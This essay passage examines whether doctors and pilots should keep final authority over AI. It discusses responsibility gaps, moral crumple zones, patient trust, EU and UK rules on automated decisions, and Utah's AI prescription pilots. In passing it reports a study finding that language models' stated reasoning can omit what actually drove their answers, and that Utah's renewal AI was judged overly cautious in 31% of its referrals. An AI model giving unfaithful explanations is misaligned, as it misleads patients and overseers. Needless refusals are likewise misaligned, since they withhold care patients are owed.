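The best reason for giving a professional both responsibility and the final say is that a professional can refuse. An airline loses money when a captain won't take off in bad weather, and a hospital may save money when a doctor sends patients home early, and both employers can put pressure on their staff. But the captain and the doctor hold licences that their employers didn't issue and couldn't restore if they were lost, and the captain will be on board if the aircraft crashes. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport and an independent decision-maker. Software that an airline buys and configures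 isn't independent of the airline in this way. A professional with the final say may therefore protect people from commercial pressure as well as from software errors.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that a machine can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways nobody programmed. Matthias argued that its maker and operator may then lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.

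In 2007 Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the drunk-robots argument, applied the problem to weapons. In his example, an autonomous weapon chooses to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers didn't choose the target, and they may have warned that the weapon could choose badly. The officer who sent it out couldn't predict what it would do. That leaves the weapon itself, but guilt, shame and punishment make little sense for a machine. Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

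In a parallel medical case, an AI recommends a treatment for reasons nobody can reconstruct, and the patient dies. The programmer never saw the patient, the hospital bought a system that had passed its tests, and the doctor followed advice that was usually good.

In their 2019 paper, though, Sparrow and Hatherley deny that AI in medicine creates a responsibility gap. They point out that doctors constantly act without knowing what will happen. An oncologist can't be sure that a patient's cancer will respond to a drug. If the patient dies, people ask whether prescribing the drug was reasonable given what the oncologist knew at the time. They can ask the same about a doctor who relied on an AI. Pleading that nobody understands how the AI works doesn't help the doctor, because doctors also prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain.

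Sparrow and Hatherley then hold the designer responsible for the AI's design and performance. The doctor and the hospital usually share responsibility for using it, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output. If they all did what they should have, nobody is to blame, just as nobody is to blame for an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Sparrow and Hatherley think a real gap in responsibility would open only if the AI had agency of its own, or something close to it, and they did not expect such a system soon. That condition may reconcile their reply with Sparrow's earlier argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Their reply needs more defence now than it did in 2019, since developers have built AI agents that pursue goals over many steps.

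The comparison with drugs fits best when a doctor does the prescribing. If an AI treats patients by itself, no doctor acts on its output, so the developer and the hospital must answer questions such as whether the hospital checked how the system performed on patients like its own, and whether anyone noticed when its results got worse. Hospitals would have to keep checking, because a developer can change an AI overnight, whereas a drug should be the same in every packet. But a court or regulator can investigate these questions, so Sparrow and Hatherley's reply closes the responsibility gap whether or not a doctor makes the decision.

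### The nearest human takes the blame

Keeping a person in charge can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. She calls this the moral crumple zone, because the person protects the technology and the company behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a collision.

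In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but Uber had created a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a car mostly drove itself.

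Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has asked Wachter whether a similar job would be fair to doctors. She describes a doctor who has learned to trust an AI after it was right the last 20 times. Then the AI makes a mistake, and the patient sues the doctor.

The doctor's workload can make this worse. Suppose a hospital asks one doctor to sign 600 prescriptions drafted by AI in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 48 seconds for each. If one of them kills a patient, her signature is on it, although the hospital set the quota and a company built the software. She had some control, because she could have slowed down and argued with her manager, but much less than her signature suggests. It would be unfair to treat her as if she had chosen the drug herself.

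The AMA tries to protect its members from this. Under the policy that Tyroch reprints, developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for harm caused by a system fault or a misdiagnosis. An organisation that makes an AI compulsory, and thereby stops doctors from reducing a risk, must take the liability. Doctors should not be liable for how the technology performs if they neither know of a safety concern nor have reason to.

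These protections are reasonable, but they weaken the case for giving doctors the final say. If a developer can be held accountable for an autonomous system's misdiagnosis, a doctor isn't the only one who can be. And if doctors can still overrule every system, they have authority over decisions for which developers are accountable, at least when the doctor had no reason to suspect a fault.

### An experiment with a drone

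People may also stop feeling responsible when a machine narrows their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues tested this in *Don't blame me* (2026) with 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten videos of a self-flying delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled an emergency, such as dangerous weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all.

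One group could choose any of the six actions. For three other groups, a support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The system was simulated and always left the best action available, but in the tenth video every action led to a crash because the researchers wanted every participant to experience at least one crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they, the AI and its developer were morally responsible.

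People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they knew less and had played a smaller part in causing the crash. Having two or four actions instead of six made no significant difference to how responsible people felt.

The support system made flying safer only when it left participants a single action. Participants in that group made better and faster decisions, but those with two or four actions did not do significantly better than those with six. The single-action version was also the only one that reduced people's sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all in such a case.

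The groups did not differ over the developer's responsibility. It is less clear whether they differed over the AI's, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its detailed results include a difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants in every group attributed some responsibility to the AI, which conflicts with most philosophical theories of who can be a moral agent.

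The participants were not trained operators, and no real drone crashed. More importantly, how responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth video, yet participants who had several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had only one. They may have been thinking partly of earlier crashes. But if the pattern holds for real overseers, some will blame themselves for disasters they couldn't have prevented, simply because they had several options, which would make them effective crumple zones.

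Participants given only one action could still reject it, but that wouldn't have rescued the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because the person formally has an alternative but can't use it to prevent the harm. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices so that a human appears to be in charge. They agree with earlier work by Sterz and colleagues that such oversight is neither effective nor morally responsible, and that it shouldn't satisfy laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

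The doctor with 48 seconds per prescription is in a similar position if a proper check takes five minutes. She can refuse any of the 600 prescriptions, but she doesn't have time to find out which one to refuse. Legally requiring her signature would give patients someone to blame but would not protect them.

### Who should answer for the machine

The accountability argument shows that somebody must answer for a machine's decisions, but not that this must be the doctor or pilot. After an airliner crashes, bereaved families usually seek compensation from the airline or the manufacturer. The captain has often died in the crash, and could not have afforded the compensation.

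Holding the system's maker responsible is often a better way to prevent further deaths than holding the doctor responsible. Taking away a doctor's licence protects only that doctor's future patients, whereas a maker that corrects a fault protects patients in every hospital that uses the system. If the maker refuses, a regulator can order the system off the market. The hospital or airline should be responsible for what the maker doesn't control, such as choosing a suitable system, training staff and acting on complaints.

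Companies can avoid blame in ways a doctor cannot. An AI system's maker can accuse the hospital of misusing it, and the hospital can accuse the maker of building it badly, while the family waits for an answer. The maker can also go bankrupt, or write contracts that forbid customers to discuss faults. The AMA wants insurers and public programmes to refuse payment for any system covered by such a gag clause, and whoever enforces the clause to be liable for the harm.

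A legislature could deal with much of this by making one organisation liable for compensating the patient and letting it recover the money from others later. It could also require each hospital to name a senior employee who can switch the system off and who loses her post if she ignores signs of danger. She would have the authority and accountability that the pilots' principle demands, without having to approve any prescriptions. She would be less independent of the hospital than a doctor with her own licence, unless the law gave her similar protection.

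Few places have rules like these. Axios reports that liability for AI's errors remains largely unaddressed, and Wachter told Tradeoffs that nobody really knows whom to sue if a doctor hasn't signed the note. A patient harmed by an autonomous AI might therefore have nobody to hold liable. That is a good reason to keep a doctor in charge for now, but it would no longer apply if the law changed.

Keeping a person in charge purely for accountability could also lead to more deaths. Suppose that mistakes would kill 50 in every million patients if a machine worked alone, and 80 if a doctor could overrule it. If the purpose of accountability is to make care safer, giving the doctor the final say defeats that purpose. Someone might reply that bereaved families are owed a person who answers for the death, whatever the effect on safety. But it is surely better to spare 30 families that loss, even if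 the other 50 can hold only a hospital to account rather than a doctor. If the figures were reversed, the 30 lives saved would be reason enough for the doctor to keep the final say.

A hospital is much worse than a doctor at answering to a patient in person. A widow may want to hear what happened from someone who knew her husband rather than read a letter from the legal department. A doctor could explain the decision without having made it, though she would be passing on somebody else's reasons. If the widow is owed more than that, it must be because of what doctors owe their patients as people, since the need for someone to blame can be met without doctors.

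## The argument that people are owed human judgement, trust and care

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, however accurate it is, because a machine, unlike a doctor, cannot owe them anything.

### Trust and reliance

Hatherley imagines a burglar, Stan, who has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday for a month. Stan relies on Jane to do the same next Monday, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Hatherley contrasts Stan with Brendan, a chronically ill patient whose GP, Dr Smith, has looked after him for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, Brendan goes to her, confident that she will help. He relies on Dr Smith, but he also trusts her.

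Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. Russell Hardin thought that trusting people means believing they take your interests into account because those interests are yours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones see goodwill as central to trust. On another account, relying on people means predicting what they will do, whereas trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. For example, once Dr Smith has accepted Brendan as a patient, she is obliged to try to help him, and he can blame her if she doesn't.

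An AI system fails all these tests, according to Hatherley. It can't have good motives because it has no motives at all, and it can't have obligations because nobody can sensibly blame it for a wrong diagnosis. He writes that people are confident that the sun will rise in the east without trusting it to do so.

This would matter little if doctors used AI as they use a stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor who interpreted the results. But Hatherley accepts here too that doctors will have to defer to AI once it outperforms them, which would leave patients depending on a system that has no obligations to them.

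Hatherley quotes two writers who require less for trust than he does. Alex London thinks that anyone who wants people to trust a system must make its accuracy, compared with the alternatives, a central concern. Zachary Lipton says that if trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy. Hatherley is probably right that this isn't what people mean by trusting a doctor, but it doesn't follow that patients need the kind of trust he has in mind.

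Some of the benefits he lists don't seem to require a human doctor. Patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal embarrassing facts and stick to a treatment. Trust in a reliable machine might have the same effects, and some people may find it easier to tell a machine how much they drink.

Trust is harder to replace where patients can't check what they are getting. Dr Smith could recommend a pointless operation because she earns a fee for it, and Brendan depends on her conscience to stop her. Replacing her with an AI would remove her motive to cheat him, but the AI's owner might have one too. If a company sells both a drug and the AI that recommends it, Brendan needs to know that somebody honest is checking the recommendations. Patients would therefore need to trust institutions, a kind of trust Hatherley leaves out of his paper. They already trust blood banks, whose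 staff have obligations to them even though they never meet.

Brendan would still lose something if a machine replaced Dr Smith altogether. He might accept a somewhat higher risk of a wrong diagnosis to keep her. But he doesn't have to choose if Dr Smith can use the machine's diagnosis and remain his doctor.

### When accuracy doesn't settle the treatment

Even a perfect diagnosis can leave more than one reasonable treatment, as with early prostate cancer. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with cancer detected by a blood test to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* reports the results after a median follow-up of 15 years.

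| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Cancer spread to distant parts of the body | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Disease progressed clinically | 25.9% | 10.5% | 11.0% |

The differences in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the cancer spread in about twice as many of the monitored men. However, over six years, surgery did more harm than monitoring to sexual function and continence, and radiotherapy did more harm to sexual and bowel function, according to *Modelling the lifetime cost-effectiveness of radical prostatectomy, radiotherapy and active monitoring*.

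Suppose two men of 62 receive this diagnosis. One can't sleep for thinking about the tumour and would put up with a great deal to be rid of it. The other has recently remarried and dreads impotence more than a modest extra risk from the cancer. The first man would be right to choose surgery, and the second to choose monitoring. The second man can also change his mind. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments* reports that 54% of the men assigned to monitoring in the trial changed treatment within ten years.

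A machine that recommended surgery to both men would have to weigh one kind of harm against another. Surgery spared about 4.7 men in every 100 from having their cancer spread. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that it also left 30 in every 100 with a lasting sexual or urinary problem they would otherwise have avoided. If nothing else mattered, surgery would be right only for a man who thought the spread of his cancer more than about six times as bad as such a problem. Data about tumours cannot show whether a particular man thinks that.

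The trial's figures would differ for many patients today. More than a third of the men had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, and their doctors monitored them mainly by blood tests, without modern MRI scans. Better monitoring might make surgery less attractive, but patients would still have to weigh the same kinds of harm.

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) worries about who sets those weights. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. If designers fix and hide the value judgements in such a system, she warns, medicine could move back towards a time when doctors decided what was good for their patients. But she also thinks AI could help patients if its designers made it "value-flexible". For instance, the system could ask each of the two men how he feels about impotence, incontinence and living with an untreated cancer, which a doctor with ten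 minutes per patient may never do, and then rank the treatments by his answers.

The argument from values therefore shows that the patient should choose. It gives doctors a special role only if they are better than machines at helping people work out what they want. Sparrow and Hatherley think they are, because machines can't stand behind what they say about how to live, and people should take such advice only from someone who can. This seems most convincing for patients who want advice. A frightened man who asks his doctor "What would you do?" is asking someone who could have the same illness one day. Other patients only want the figures and time to think.

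### Advice that nobody can explain

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that it is easier to accommodate a patient's values than to explain the machine's recommendation to her. If she dislikes the recommendation, the doctor can talk to her about it and look for an alternative. Explanation is harder. In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient share what they know and then decide together, but many of the most accurate AI systems are black boxes. People can see what goes in and what comes out but can't tell why one leads to the other. A deep neural network can contain millions of numbers adjusted during training, and reading them tells even its designers very little.

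In Bjerring and Busch's example, a network that is more accurate than any expert gives a woman called Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. It ranks the removal of both breasts well above chemotherapy and hormones as a treatment. Mary would much rather take hormones. She asks why her risk is so high and why hormones score so badly, and her doctor can say only that the network is very reliable. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make an informed decision, even if she knows the side effects of every option.

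London would point to aspirin, which doctors long prescribed without understanding how it worked. Bjerring and Busch reply that an expert somewhere can usually explain more. Even when none can, the doctor can describe the drug's trials to a patient, including who took part, how researchers ran them, and how large the benefit was. But a network's prediction might depend on a mixture of education, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy that nobody could make sense of.

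This reply compares a drug's trial results with a network's inner workings, but researchers can run trials of networks too. They could test this one on thousands of women and report how often it was right for women of Mary's age and ethnicity. Her doctor could then tell her the same kinds of facts as he would about a drug. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can provide much of the explanation patients need.

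But Mary would still lack a reason she could check. If her doctor could tell her that the score was high because her mother had breast cancer, Mary might reply that she was adopted. By explaining the score, the doctor would have treated her with respect and also enabled her to correct the prediction.

Mary could now ask a chatbot for its reasons, but those it gave might not be the real ones. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. People do this too, and philosophers disagree about whether AI should have to be more transparent than a human expert.

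Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that it can be right to use an AI that is less accurate than the best doctor reasonably available, if the AI is faster or cheaper.

Their example of why speed matters is sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection in which each hour of delay raises the risk of death by roughly 8%. Suppose doctors classify 90 of 100 patients correctly. Five patients die because the doctors miss their sepsis, and ten more die because the doctors recognise it too late. An AI classifies only 80 correctly and misses ten cases, all of them fatal, but it catches the rest in time, so ten patients die instead of 15. The AI also raises more false alarms, but these do little harm because the treatment is mostly antibiotics and fluids.

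A cheaper AI could save lives indirectly if the hospital spent the savings on other patients. Mainz and colleagues add that it matters which patients benefit. Many people would object if a hospital missed a few more stomach cancers so that it could treat broken ankles a little better.

Similar reasoning applies to Mary, although it doesn't answer her directly, since she wants an explanation rather than a faster or cheaper prediction. If 90 in 100 women like her survive when they follow the network, and 80 in 100 survive when they follow a doctor who can explain everything, Mary has a very good reason to follow the network. She would be giving up an explanation, which has real value, and she should be the one to decide whether the better chance of survival is worth that loss.

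The sepsis example is also a problem for the argument that doctors should be barred because a machine is more accurate. If a less accurate machine can save more lives because it is quicker, a less accurate doctor who is quicker than the machine could too.

### Care, and the time for it

Sparrow and Hatherley also object that machines can't care about patients. They think care is part of what medicine is for, and that it helps treatment work, since people may ignore advice about smoking or diet from a doctor who seems indifferent to them. They concede that a patient might reasonably prefer a machine that cured her to a caring doctor who might not. But they doubt that patients will ever face such a stark choice, because medicine that involves care is likely to be more effective.

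The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes that AI will lead to more care. In his book *Deep Medicine* he predicts that it will take over much of the routine work and leave doctors more time to talk to patients. In *High hopes for "Deep Medicine"?*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2020) expect employers to use that time differently.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day for 15 minutes each, and AI saves five minutes of note-taking per visit. The clinic could let her spend those five minutes talking with the patient, or it could cut each visit to ten minutes and book 30 patients. A private clinic would earn more by booking more patients, and a public one would shorten its waiting list. Managers can also count patients easily but can hardly measure care.

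Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that AI will save doctors much time. When electronic records made it easier to write things down, hospitals demanded more records. AI systems need data too, and doctors who want to remain in charge will have to check what the systems produce. Topol admits that employers could use AI to squeeze doctors harder, and he calls on doctors to resist. Sparrow and Hatherley point out that American doctors failed to stop bad record-keeping software, and that doctors who fear for their jobs will be in a weaker position.

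They are probably right about the economics. But seeing ten more patients a day is also a benefit, especially for people who now wait weeks for an appointment. It would be strange to count the lost conversation against AI and ignore the patients who could finally see somebody.

Hatherley (2023) predicts in his doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue*, that AI will also damage empathy and communication between doctors and patients. Several studies have since compared doctors with chatbots, and the chatbots have usually seemed more empathetic.

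Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions that verified doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT. Health professionals who did not know who had written each answer rated about 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with about 5% of the doctors'. But the chatbot's answers were roughly four times as long, the doctors were writing to strangers in their spare time, and no patients rated the answers.

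In a Google study published in *Nature* in 2025, actors playing patients exchanged typed messages with primary care doctors and with a chatbot called AMIE. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and both the actors and a panel of specialist doctors judged it better on most measures, including empathy. But the actors weren't ill, and most doctors don't usually see patients by text message. Howcroft and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 comparisons of this kind, and the AI was rated significantly more empathetic in 13 of them. These studies show that chatbots write kinder messages than busy doctors do, but not how patients would feel about a machine at a hospital bedside.

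In nine experiments with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences and told them that either a person or an AI had written the replies. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person was responsible. This supports Sparrow and Hatherley's view that patients want somebody to care, not just to sound caring. It also gives clinics a motive to lie to patients by putting doctors' names on messages written by AI.

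In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) suggest that people's idea of empathy could change. If patients get used to machines that are always available, confident and agreeable, they may come to see empathy as a technical performance. They may also think less of a doctor who admits she isn't sure.

A doctor can care for a patient without choosing the treatment. Sparrow and Hatherley disagree, at least in part, writing that if patients don't believe their doctor is really making the decisions, it is hard to see how they could feel that she is caring for them. But nurses care for patients while following a doctor's orders, and Sparrow and Hatherley say that nurses increasingly provide the care that people express through touch and gesture. Their argument about conversation is stronger. When a doctor asks questions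 to reach a diagnosis, the talk can wander to a patient's dead husband or fear of hospitals. If a machine collects the answers, hospitals will have to set aside time for that talk, and they may not do so.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, generally require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

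An AI that decided by itself who got a hip replacement would almost certainly fall under Article 22. It is less clear whether an AI's diagnosis would, if a doctor then chose the treatment.

The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for how likely that person was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise people would have nobody to hold to the rules. By the same logic, if hospital staff almost always followed an AI's score when they allocated intensive care beds, the score might count as the decision, even if a doctor signed the form.

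In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said that such customers can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Bjerring and Busch's Mary could presumably rely on this ruling if a machine alone had decided on her treatment.

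Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which they are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. Britain went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act permits most of these decisions as long as people can find out about them, object, and get a human to intervene. It keeps the general ban, with narrow exceptions, for decisions that use sensitive data, so the old protection survives mainly for decisions such as medical ones, which use health data. The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

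The American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have any general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part in them and hear the reasons, ensure that the state treats people as individuals, or prevent wider harm to society. He finds that none of these justifies the right in general. He would rather give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A person could challenge a machine that was inaccurate or discriminatory, but couldn't demand a human decision merely because a machine had made the original one.

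That seems right for most official decisions. A person turned down for a benefit needs the correct answer and a way to appeal. An official can reject her unfairly and still write reasons that look sound. But Huq's alternative does less for patients who object to the machine itself.

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the medical ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend that right for three reasons: doctors help patients form and act on their own values, AI systems can be biased and opaque, and people can have rational worries about AI's effects on society. The last reason is unusual because it would let a patient, out of concern for other people, refuse an AI system that was better for her.

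A right to refuse AI is worth little unless patients can see a human doctor instead, so a state that recognised this right couldn't bar doctors from diagnosing. It would probably also have to pay some of them to keep doing so, since patients who can't afford a private doctor couldn't otherwise use the right. Defenders of a ban could reply that a right to refuse treatment has never entitled patients to whatever alternative they like. For example, a patient who refuses an operation can't require a surgeon to perform a worse one. This is a fair objection to making the state pay, but a much weaker reason to punish a doctor who is willing to help a patient who knows the risks.

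### Why pilots have less to gain from these arguments

Few of these arguments support keeping human pilots. Passengers on the same flight mostly want to arrive safely and on time, so there is no equivalent of the two men with prostate cancer. Passengers don't confide in the captain or need to understand why the aircraft descended when it did. Article 22 doesn't help either, because an autopilot doesn't make decisions about people based on their personal data. Pilots do have obligations to their passengers, and a calm voice from the cockpit may reassure a nervous flyer. But if pilotless aircraft crashed less often, few passengers would probably accept a greater risk of dying in order to have a pilot with obligations to them.

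A captain sometimes makes a decision about one person, such as whether to divert for a passenger with chest pains when 180 others want to get home. Somebody should weigh those interests, but could do so from the ground or the cabin.

Judges have a stronger claim than doctors to keep their role. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation, which distinguishes a prison sentence from a parking fine. A machine might predict reoffending more accurately than a judge, but it can't condemn anyone or take the blame for a mistake. A defendant also can't go elsewhere. It makes sense to insist that a person hear him and answer for the sentence, even if that person relies on a formula to predict reoffending.

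These arguments apply more strongly to some doctors than to others. An oncologist who tells a woman that her cancer has come back needs to know what she wants from the time she has left, and should probably be somebody she trusts. The pathologist who examined her biopsy has never met her, and she wants from him roughly what a passenger wants from a pilot. A law that protected human judgement on these grounds would protect the oncologist's role, but not the pathologist's if a machine read biopsies better.

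## The argument for licensing machines and leaving people a choice

A state could license any machine that proves competent to read biopsies, still allow pathologists to read them, and let hospitals or patients choose between the two.

A machine can be good enough to license long before it is good enough to justify barring anyone from practice. Suppose that of every 100 patients with some infection, 90 recover if a doctor treats them, 80 if a machine does, and 50 if nobody does. Licensing the machine in a district without a doctor would mean 30 more recoveries per 100 patients, but barring doctors in a district that has them would mean ten fewer.

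### A licence modelled on a doctor's

The central proposal for licensing clinical AI is *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026), which JAMA published in April. It covers AI agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether doctors with AI will give better care than AI alone, but they agree on how AI should be admitted to practice.

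Alon Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The steps are:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialist exams, and must do at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, much as new doctors do in residency. It has to treat a set number of patients, and human clinicians who review its cases must find its performance adequate.
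3. It gets a licence for particular tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence lasts a year or two, with monitoring throughout, and then needs renewing.

Because the licence expires, a regulator could presumably end it by declining to renew it, without first proving that the AI had harmed somebody.

The exams are probably the easiest step. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the licensing examination in 2023, when few people would have let it run a clinic. Most of the useful evidence would come from the supervised period and later monitoring. Bergman also wants each clinic to test the AI on its own patients. He cites a sepsis warning system from Epic, a medical records company, as proof that the good results a vendor reports may not hold in a particular hospital.

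Under the plan, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by fees from developers. The office's certificates would bind the states, but each state would still make its own rules on supervision and on which tasks an AI may do.

This argument rests heavily on the shortage of clinicians. AI could help existing doctors see more patients, or it could treat some patients by itself. Bergman argues that helping existing doctors work faster can't make up for tens of thousands of missing ones, and that seeing more patients may burn out those who remain. If ten doctors each become 20% faster, their clinic gains the equivalent of two more, but a clinic with no doctors gains nothing. Doctors elsewhere could see its patients by video, though they would then have less time for their own.

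The shortage is also a good reason not to bar the remaining doctors, at least until machines can treat everyone those doctors now see.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah already lets AI do a small part of a doctor's job without passing exams or holding a formal licence. The state can temporarily suspend a rule for one company to test whether the rule still makes sense. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic, an AI health company, renew prescriptions for a year. Both sides signed it in October 2025. The federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

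The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs covers chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances and injections. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191.

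In the first phase, a physician must authorise every renewal. The AI may later send renewals straight to the pharmacist, who can refer doubtful ones to a physician. Accounts differ on how much physicians check after that. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a retrospective review of the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample.

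During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the physicians who checked agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, only disagreements got a second review, so it could raise the AI's score but never lower it. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case to a physician, the physicians found it overly cautious 31% of the time.

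The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefit either, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit to trick the system.

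In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the programme to be suspended immediately. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Their main medical objection, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, was that people who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years." The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board.

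This is a serious objection, because a doctor who renews a prescription may notice that the patient no longer needs the drug. But Doctronic says that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI may question patients more thoroughly than those clinicians do. Doctronic has an interest in saying this, and someone should measure how often it happens. The state also limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

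State officials refused to suspend the programme. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they told the board they would try to address its concerns, and they later set up a joint working group with it. They also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones.

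The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes another change. Originally the AI could leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs needs 250, and the state must still approve the move. That is an improvement, since doing well with blood pressure drugs is little evidence that the AI will do well with antidepressants. But 250 is still a small number for finding rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 250.

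Utah went further in October 2026, when a company called Nolla Health began using AI to diagnose mild to moderate acne and write first-time prescriptions for creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. John Whyte of the American Medical Association says an AI practising alone should meet standards as high as those for humans, and doubts that it can.

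To reach each new phase, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient who shouldn't have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*. This is a sensible way to catch a bad machine, but it can also fail an excellent one. Suppose that on some yes-or-no question doctors are right 90% of the time and a machine is right 97% of the time. They must disagree in at least 7% of cases, so the better machine would fail. Utah's method can show that an AI is about as good as the doctors who check it, but the case for barring those doctors would need a test based on what happens to patients.

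### The FDA considers exams for machines

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell, and it has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025), an earlier case for licensing AI, points out that most of these tools do one narrow job. A tool that looks for fractures can be tested on a few thousand X-rays. A chatbot that answers any medical question is much harder to test, because nobody can list all the questions.

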